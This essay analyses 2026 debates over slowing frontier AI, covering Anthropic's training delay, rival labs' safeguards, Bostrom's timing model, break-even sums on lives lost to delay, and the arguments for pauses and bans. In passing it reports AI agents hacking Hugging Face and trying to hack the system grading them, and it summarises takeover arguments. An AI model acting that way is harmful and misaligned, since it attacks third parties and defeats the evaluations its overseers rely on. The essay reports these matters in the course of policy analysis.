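Amodei has some reason to call the six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic were six months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival kept going, the delay would use up 23 per cent of the lead. By his account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

The delay looks much smaller when measured by how much later dangerous AI will arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has postponed one training run, but its researchers are still looking for better algorithms with the models they already have. If the lead is measured in capabilities, two or three days is less than 2 per cent of six months.

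A short wait repeated with every new model does more than a longer one-time delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60-day minimum that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would each delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate the effect of a stricter rule, under which companies could use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make AI more capable.

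| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher: about 2 weeks; automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
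| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher: about 2 months; automation of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | Rapid AI-driven acceleration of AI research: about a year | Larsen and Dean |

All these figures come from one research group or its model, and that group's forecasts had been badly wrong a few months earlier. The difference between two days and five is therefore too uncertain to rely on. The ordering is more believable, since it follows from how much research each measure interrupts.

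The estimate of two to three days also doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile. Anthropic wanted better security before it had a more valuable model to steal, and the delay gives it six weeks to work on that, regardless of the effect on the date of superintelligence. Anthropic has also moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which Zarkesh counts among its "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". A sceptical reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could help answer this question if Anthropic lets them publish how it used its computing power during those weeks.

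Anthropic had no pressing financial reason to hurry. Eleven days before the announcement, it had made its stock market debut after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its willingness to delay training will face a harder test when a rival is about to overtake it.

Even a company that used up its whole lead might not gain enough time. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so a six-month lead would provide a quarter to a half of that time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. On either view, one careful company cannot get enough time by being first, and will need its rivals to slow down too.

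### Do rivals copy the safeguards?

AI developers have sometimes copied each other's safety commitments, which is encouraging. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own version within three months, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, then called for similar steps across the industry.

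Both cases had other influences besides Anthropic's example. The British government had asked companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Coxon's resignation four days before Amodei's essay had drawn enormous public attention. Mok doesn't doubt the executives' sincerity but warns against overlooking their financial, competitive and political interests. Altman might have accepted evaluators that month even if Anthropic had never existed, though the speed of his answer suggests that it helped to have a specific promise to match.

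Biological safeguards are a case where market pressure worked against safety. Anthropic's filters are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and Amodei said that competitors sometimes use this against the company when selling their own models. He lists the filters among nine decisions that hurt Anthropic but made AI safer. They show that the company will accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but also that rivals can benefit from a safeguard without copying it. The race to the top works best for practices that appeal to recruits and have no downside for customers, and the most important safeguards may not meet those conditions.

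Anthropic has also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Zarkesh attributes the change to competitive pressure, while Amodei defends it as necessary flexibility. A company that sets an example for its industry can also lower standards, because rivals will find it easier to drop a promise that the most safety-minded laboratory has already dropped.

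Sharing information may do more than setting an example. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Laboratories usually guard these figures closely. Zarkesh calls their release "a true olive branch" because they could help companies agree on a pace, but acknowledges that a pace based on them might suit OpenAI. Zarkesh argues later in the letter that good behaviour has little effect on rivals who don't trust the company behaving well, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic once neared a deal to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Completing such a deal would be stronger evidence of cooperation than friendly posts.

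In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that voluntary practices can work even if everyone adopts them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit in banks, but the government requires banks to have supervisors. Karpf expects evaluators without legal power either to earn a fraction of what their neighbours earn and eventually apply for jobs at the company, or to depend on its backers for comparable pay. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. METR has so far behaved better than Arthur Andersen did, as its public criticism of Anthropic's August risk report shows. But Anthropic still decided what to redact, which supports Karpf's point about power even if the evaluators are honest.

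Rivals can copy a careful developer's speed more easily than its safeguards. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also helped Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This matters for Amodei's wish to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, because Anthropic's advances also help China make up part of any lead.

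### How to tell whether the strategy has worked

Amodei's own standard is that Anthropic should make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google would have moved just as fast, its safeguards are a clear gain. If they would have taken a year or two longer, the six-week delay makes up for only a small part of the time lost. Former employees know how people inside the company think and decide, but they have no special knowledge of what its competitors would have done.

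The strategy would count as a success if a rival delayed a training run or held back a profitable model without a scandal or a law forcing it to, or if Congress turned practices that Anthropic pioneered into binding rules. Anthropic's conduct under pressure will reveal more about its priorities than its conduct while it leads. It has adopted a much shorter wait than the one it recommends for everyone. Lengthening that wait, or keeping it after a competitor has caught up, would be good evidence that Anthropic puts safety above its position. If it drops the wait for competitive reasons, as Zarkesh believes it dropped the pledge to halt, the strategy will have failed by its own standard, because the careful company will be behaving like the rivals it was supposed to improve.

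The strategy also needs a point at which a careful developer would give up. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders can't see whether the company has reached that conclusion, and the people who would have to reach it have built their careers and fortunes on the belief that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic announced a trigger in advance, such as a model that keeps deceiving its evaluators after further training, outsiders could judge whether it should stop.

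## Does delaying AI cost lives?

If AI would cure diseases, stopping its development would also mean that some patients die before the cures arrive. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) replied the next day by asking about the lives AI might end, and doubted that anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine.

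"Murder" is the wrong word for delaying AI, because a regulator who holds a model back for testing doesn't mean to kill anyone, and people have to weigh delays against other goods, which they don't do with murders. But someone who dies because a cure came late is a real victim, so the claim that delay costs lives should be answered with numbers.

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, makes a much better case because he says how much reduction in risk would justify a delay. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point. He thinks a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die in a decade, so his figure is probably too high, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

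Barnett also sees a symmetry between the dangers and the benefits, since an AI capable enough to kill everyone could also cure ageing. Barnett is right about ability, but a cure would take longer to have an effect because, unlike a weapon, it has to pass trials and reach patients.

Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI safer. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. That is a good reason to release models whose failures are small, but nobody can learn from a failure that nobody survives. Barnett wrote in January 2026 that current models seemed ethical in the vast majority of interactions. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face and, by Amodei's account, tried to hack the system that was grading them.

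Amodei feels the same urgency, because he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years and because he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. But he must think the time gained by slowing down is worth more than the time lost.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He counts only the interests of existing people (a person-affecting view) and leaves future generations for later work.

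In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it kills everyone with probability x, building it at once raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

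In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denies that the paper's model makes a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises. One reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would refuse, which suggests that people care about much more than life expectancy.

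Bostrom's next model asks when to launch. If people wait t years, their expected remaining life is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time they live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of everyone dying if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best wait is:

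t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If t* is zero or negative, the model favours launching at once. Some of Bostrom's results are:

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its value | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
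| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety progress is very slow, an early launch is usually better because waiting reduces the risk so little. If progress is very fast, the best wait is also short because the risk soon becomes small. Long waits make sense when progress is between these extremes and the risk starts high.

Bostrom then also assumes that people care less about distant years, that life after superintelligence is twice as good, and that people dislike gambling with their lives. Together, these assumptions increase the model's optimal wait from 8 months to 1.1 years when the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. At launch, the AI would still have a 17.9 per cent chance of killing everyone.

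The strongest case for a short delay comes from a model in which safety work speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20 per cent. Safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives, then at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for another year, before slowing again. On these assumptions, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best to follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building it at once and then pausing for 1.3 years.

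Amodei agrees that time is worth more when there is something to study. He thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, so he would slow down before AGI arrives.

Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or becoming a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause, since that pause ends when a rival catches up.

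### A break-even in present lives

A much simpler sum shows how much safety a delay has to buy. Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or 5.2 million a month, in a world of about 8.2 billion people. Suppose that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived. A month's delay would then cost the lives of this share of the population:

5.2 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.063 per cent

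Counting only people alive today, a one-month delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Both inputs are round numbers, but a 5 per cent error in either would hardly change the answer.

No AI would end all deaths at once. Even Bostrom's assumed death rate after superintelligence would leave about 6 million a year. The break-even falls in proportion to the share of deaths that AI would prevent:

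| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a month's delay | Break-even for a month (percentage points) | Break-even for a year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.2 million | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 2.6 million | 0.032 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 1.0 million | 0.013 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.26 million | 0.003 | 0.04 |

Barnett would accept a year's delay to lower the risk by ten points, which is consistent with every row of the table. His refusal to accept a decade's delay for a one-point reduction makes sense only if AI would prevent more than about 13 per cent of deaths. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would have to lower the risk by at most 1.5 points to save as many lives as the delay loses. The 60-day wait between models, which Gould and Bostock expect to delay superintelligence by 126 days, would have to lower it by at most 0.26 points.

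These figures count every death equally. Most people who die in a given month are old, and an ordinary cure would give them fewer years than the average person would lose in an extinction. If a cured patient gained 10 years and the average person lost 40 to extinction, the break-even for a month's delay would fall to about 0.016 percentage points. It would stay near 0.06 if AI gave everyone centuries more life.

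How hard it is to cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points depends on how large the risk is. If it is 10 per cent, a month's work has to remove only about 1/160 of it. If it is 0.1 per cent, the work has to remove nearly two-thirds. If it is below 0.06 per cent, a month's delay would lose more lives among people alive today than it could save, even if it removed the risk entirely. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, so he and Amodei can accept the same calculation and still disagree. Nobody can measure a change this small, and a month's delay achieves nothing if developers do no safety work during it.

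The sum also shows a problem with Bostrom's timing model. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the first year of waiting removes about two points of risk, well above the break-even of 0.76. Yet the best wait in his model is only eight months, because he gets a life expectancy of 40 years by assuming that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, more than three times the actual share. With today's death rate in his formula, the best wait is about eleven years. This is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but correcting for that would not reduce the wait to months.

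### Future people

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and neither the break-even nor Bostrom's model counts them. Even modest concern for them changes the results. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for future generations. With the death rate Bostrom used, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years, and those who waited could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

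Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, though few governments would be indifferent to extinction.

Barnett also replies that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that an AI which destroyed humanity might build its own civilisation, so the loss would be eight billion people and not the whole future. The first reply works against most long-range claims but is weak here, because if everybody dies there will certainly be no human descendants. The second depends on whether an AI civilisation would be worth having, which nobody knows.

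### Trials, access and the AI that already exists

A cure has to pass trials, and then companies have to make it and hospitals have to deliver it. The time this takes doesn't mean that a late model would cause few deaths, though people often assume it does. If every cure came exactly ten years after the model that found it, a model that arrived a month late would make every cure a month late, and the people who died because of the delay would die ten years from now. Delay causes fewer deaths when trials are the bottleneck. If existing AI already suggests more drugs than doctors can test, a better model would mostly add to the drugs waiting for trials.

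Bostrom accounts only partly for the delay before medical advances save lives. He expects AI just short of AGI to save few lives quickly, because treatments must go through clinical trials and take time to reach patients around the world. But in his models, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence is successfully developed.

The number of lives lost to delay also depends on who would have access to new treatments. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people already die of curable diseases because they cannot pay for treatment. In the extreme case, if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. But most medicines reach more people than that, and a cure that reaches a third of patients still saves a third of them, so delay would still lead to deaths,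 though fewer than if everyone had access.

If progress slowed, people would still have existing AI. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* predicts that if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5 per cent a year as people applied it to robotics and other work. The break-even calculation should therefore count only the deaths that better AI would prevent and existing AI would not.

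Barnett doubts that specialised medical AI could do enough. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because these depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose AI agents to speed up all of this work, and thinks they are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. His argument is a serious objection to slowing general AI while developing only medical AI. It also implies that cures may come long after the model that makes them possible.

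Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken the case for hurrying. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than people face today if they wait ten. Bostrom's conclusions depend on how likely such progress is, but he does not estimate that likelihood.

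### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgical patient chooses whether to take the risk, and nobody else dies if the operation fails. Everyone would share the risk of superintelligence, and they don't all want it launched at the same time. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people would lose less by waiting.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answers the general point in the forum discussion, saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it, and that he expects the decision to come from processes that are not fully legitimate. This is a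 reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it does not give any company the right to choose a date for everyone.

Supporters of speed can answer the objection that people haven't consented to the risks of AI by pointing out that patients who are dying now haven't consented to wait. A vote would include both these patients and the people who fear AI development, but neither group has a say when one company chooses the launch date.

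## Do calls to stop and calls to accelerate argue the same way?

Campaigners who don't want companies to decide when to launch AI systems disagree about what should happen instead. Some want a ban, which forbids a kind of AI permanently or until certain conditions hold. Others want a pause, which stops part of the work, such as training more capable models, with the intention of resuming it. Pacing means continuing the work more slowly. One proposal can combine these approaches. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting a bill that would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

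Opponents often blur these differences. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down. Mowshowitz complains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that many critics treated the request as a demand to slow down immediately.

### Three years of calls to stop or slow

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signers wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI that same year.

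The institute's next major appeal, in October 2025, concerned only superintelligence. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing it, with no set end date, until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

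A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody writes down a modern AI's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well on the examples it meets, and developers cannot tell from those numbers what it would pursue if it were far more capable. They argue that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have no use for people and would take the resources they live on. The first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. They therefore want every country to stop.

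They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive. The heads of AI companies were forecasting AI systems that do research better than humans within one to four years. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares hopes these forecasts are wrong but says that neither he nor any policymaker knows that they are.

The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", is much milder. Its 1,224 signers, all employees of frontier AI companies, wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which Fortune (2026) described as tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary".

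That wording attracted people who disagree about nearly everything else. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but thinks having no plan for one would be negligent. A colleague who writes as viemccoy promised to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks people may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

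By September, some of the requests were for immediate action. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the letter, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on laboratories to agree on a pacing framework "immediately" and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

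Amodei published his own plan eight days later. Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

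### "What would you do with the extra time?"

Amodei thinks the case for a pause failed in 2023 because models were not yet capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little to study in the extra time. He has since changed his mind because AI research has accelerated and AI agents carried out an attack in the summer of 2026. Researchers can now study these faults in real models, and he would use the extra time for that work.

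A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes gives a second reason why extra time matters more now. He writes that pausing for a year in the days of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have changed nothing, but that AI agents have sped up the best safety researchers so much that six more months "might decide how this goes".

People who wanted a pause in 2023 had an answer to Amodei's question. They would have used the time to write safety rules and prepare regulators, and neither task required a model that could deceive anyone. The July 2026 signers, Amodei among them, were still asking for tools that somebody could have started building three years earlier. But this only shows that the work should have begun in 2023, and people could have done it while training continued.

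Amodei's question also has a weakness as a guide to timing. There is more to learn from more capable models, so the answer keeps improving until the models are too dangerous to study. Someone who always waited for a better answer would slow down too late. To set a date, Amodei also needs an estimate of how much time is left, which he bases on the acceleration and the agents' attack.

Today's advocates of a pause agree that the time would be useful but want far more of it. Lifland and his colleagues think many years are needed. They would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government was determined to race, Lifland and his colleagues would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Much of the extra time would therefore go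 to diplomacy.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares frontier AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after learning of Anthropic's 14-day wait. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level, so the waits would total at most 84 days.

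Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether the dangers of stronger models can be seen in advance. He believes that some can, because today's models show milder forms of the faults that stronger ones will have. If he is right, developing AI slowly leaves time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to fail in ways that weaker models never reveal, in which case no pace of development is safe. Amodei also worries about authoritarian states, which is another reason he calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay.

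### What the two sides have in common

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, mostly argue that a rival will win or that delay causes deaths. Their language often resembles that of people who want to stop AI development. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, collects statements from both sides and compares them to religious prophecies of the end times. The table lists some of these statements alongside claims by other people on each side.

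| Component | Calls to stop or slow | Calls to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Last chance | Soares: without a quick effort, people may never get a chance to respond | Sacks: the American lead is six to nine months. Leavy: whoever wins AI, wins |
| Maximal stakes | Yudkowsky, quoted by Lindsay: "literally everyone on Earth will die" | Aschenbrenner: the survival of the free world is at stake. Andreessen: slowing AI is a form of murder |
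| Insider authority | 1,224 employees want the means to slow down; OpenAI's chief scientist doubts that full speed can last | Sam Altman, quoted by Lindsay: "the takeoff has started". Aschenbrenner writes as a former OpenAI researcher |
| Normal process is too slow | Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard; state lawmakers want laboratories to agree at once | The Trump administration wants fewer regulations; Leavy would cut tests before release |
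| Remedy | Pacing, a pause or a worldwide ban | Fewer rules, more data centres and public money |

Some people's statements support both sides. Altman announced the takeoff in 2025 and backed a slowdown in 2026. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Musk quickly backed one too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Hassabis has also predicted that AI will bring a golden age in which people colonise the galaxy. Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before it had that name, rejects Yudkowsky's thesis as "extremely incorrect". The insiders' testimony is good evidence that they expect AI to be very powerful, but it does not settle what anyone should do about it.

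The public can also easily overestimate how much insiders agree. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how this happened in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited it when he proposed steps towards global AI governance. He said that "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war.

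Fisher and Severini object that this presented one group's warning as the view of the whole field. Other experts thought AGI would be wholly good, and others doubted that AI would transform society at all. Guterres also made the statement sound stronger than it was, since a person can want preventing extinction to be a priority while thinking extinction very unlikely.

They put the hopeful and the fearful in one camp, the "transformationalists", because both believe that AGI is coming and will change everything. They argue that this camp differs from the sceptics mainly in its beliefs about history. People disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Even Hinton, who signed the statement, has said that the split between optimists and pessimists is a matter of mood and that he is "mildly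 depressed".

The study is a close reading of arguments, so it shows how one very influential reader understood the statement, not how the public did. Some of the disagreement has become easier to test since the study appeared in January 2025. For example, METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic without relying on a theory of history, though it could not say how long the acceleration would last.

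Like the 2023 statement, which was not a poll of scientists, the July 2026 letter does not show what the industry as a whole thinks. Mowshowitz quotes a count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, which found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many signatories were very senior, and people who did not sign may still agree.

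### Which mistake could people undo?

The two positions use similar language, but they are not equally risky. A government that stops AI development and later finds that the danger was small can let the work resume, but if a developer builds an AI that escapes human control, there may be nobody who can undo it.

Grace (2026) relies on this asymmetry in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much of it. She also finds it hard to believe that a stop would last extremely long, because a society that had given up something so valuable would remember wanting it. Her reasoning depends on the danger being substantial. For someone who thinks the danger is tiny, the main irreversible loss is the patients who die while they wait.

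A worldwide ban is much harder to reverse than a pause at one company. To enforce one, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips without international monitoring. They would also forbid research into more efficient AI methods. As methods improve, a developer needs fewer chips to build the same AI, so without a ban on this research, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller collections of chips. Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to be ready to destroy a data centre whose owners defy the ban.

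Governments would have to create these powers quickly, apply them everywhere and keep them until somebody declared superintelligence safe. The October 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting its prohibition but does not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree. An inspectorate whose budget and authority depended on the ban would have reason to find the evidence insufficient. Grace is probably right that people would still want AI, but that would not be enough to lift the ban if a treaty required every major power's consent to change the rules. The emergency powers that worried researchers in the geoengineering debate carried the same danger.

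Some opponents go much further, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who in Lindsay's account warns that fear of AI and of climate change is preparing the way for global tyranny. Mowshowitz is impatient with people who say this about any groundwork for a deal, whatever its contents. His best argument is that unprepared governments will have to use "much worse mechanisms" if they suddenly decide they must act. People who fear emergency powers therefore have a reason to support the July letter, because tools designed in advance can include limits.

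A pause by one company would need no new government powers, but the company might lose its lead for good. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who is in front without creating "the wider deliberative process that is currently missing", as quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay. Even with the extra time a pause gives, somebody would still have to organise that deliberation.

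*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) presents the call to stop as a conditional pause. One company stops its capabilities work, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Irving doubts that promising to pause if others do would be easier, because companies would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions.

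Irving's plan roughly limits how much the company could lose. A 30-day trial that nobody joined would use up about a third of the 93-day American lead over China, and the company would then resume work. If advances in AI are speeding up AI research, a month's pause now could leave the company more than a month behind later, so it might not regain its place. Still, the risk is much smaller than that of an open-ended halt, which is the version critics of unilateral pauses usually attack.

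How much the two sides differ on reversibility depends on the remedy. Preparing tools doesn't commit anyone to using them, and a short conditional pause risks losing part of a lead. A permanent worldwide ban might be nearly as hard to undo as some of the things its supporters fear, though not as hard as extinction.

### Do both sides serve the industry?

Some critics reject both kinds of argument. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that hopes and fears about superintelligence both make AI executives look like humanity's indispensable guardians. Each company can then justify speed by pointing to a less careful rival, so that "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". The public hears less about warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm, or about the Memphis neighbourhood where Musk's AI company pollutes the air.

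*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explains how this can happen without cynicism. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people gives a figure that outweighs any present harm. The result looks neutral because everybody opposes extinction, but it leaves out rights and dignity, which are hard to count. The paper adds that harm to human rights could itself lead to catastrophe by weakening democracies until they can no longer coordinate against a serious threat, and that this longer chain of causes gets much less attention.

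This is a fair criticism of arguments that depend on the far future. It is weaker against arguments about people alive today, for whom a month's delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by a small fraction of a percentage point. The paper's example of misdirected money is also less striking in context, because the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research is under 3 per cent of the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI.

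The charge of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but points out that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, whose competitors would be forced to adopt tests it already uses. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. The charge fits a ban less well, because Casar and Sanders want to outlaw the product that the leading companies are trying to build, so their proposal is hard to read as advertising for it. Campaigners for a ban also attack the companies. When Amodei published his policy essay in June 2026, Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide and not just its deployment.

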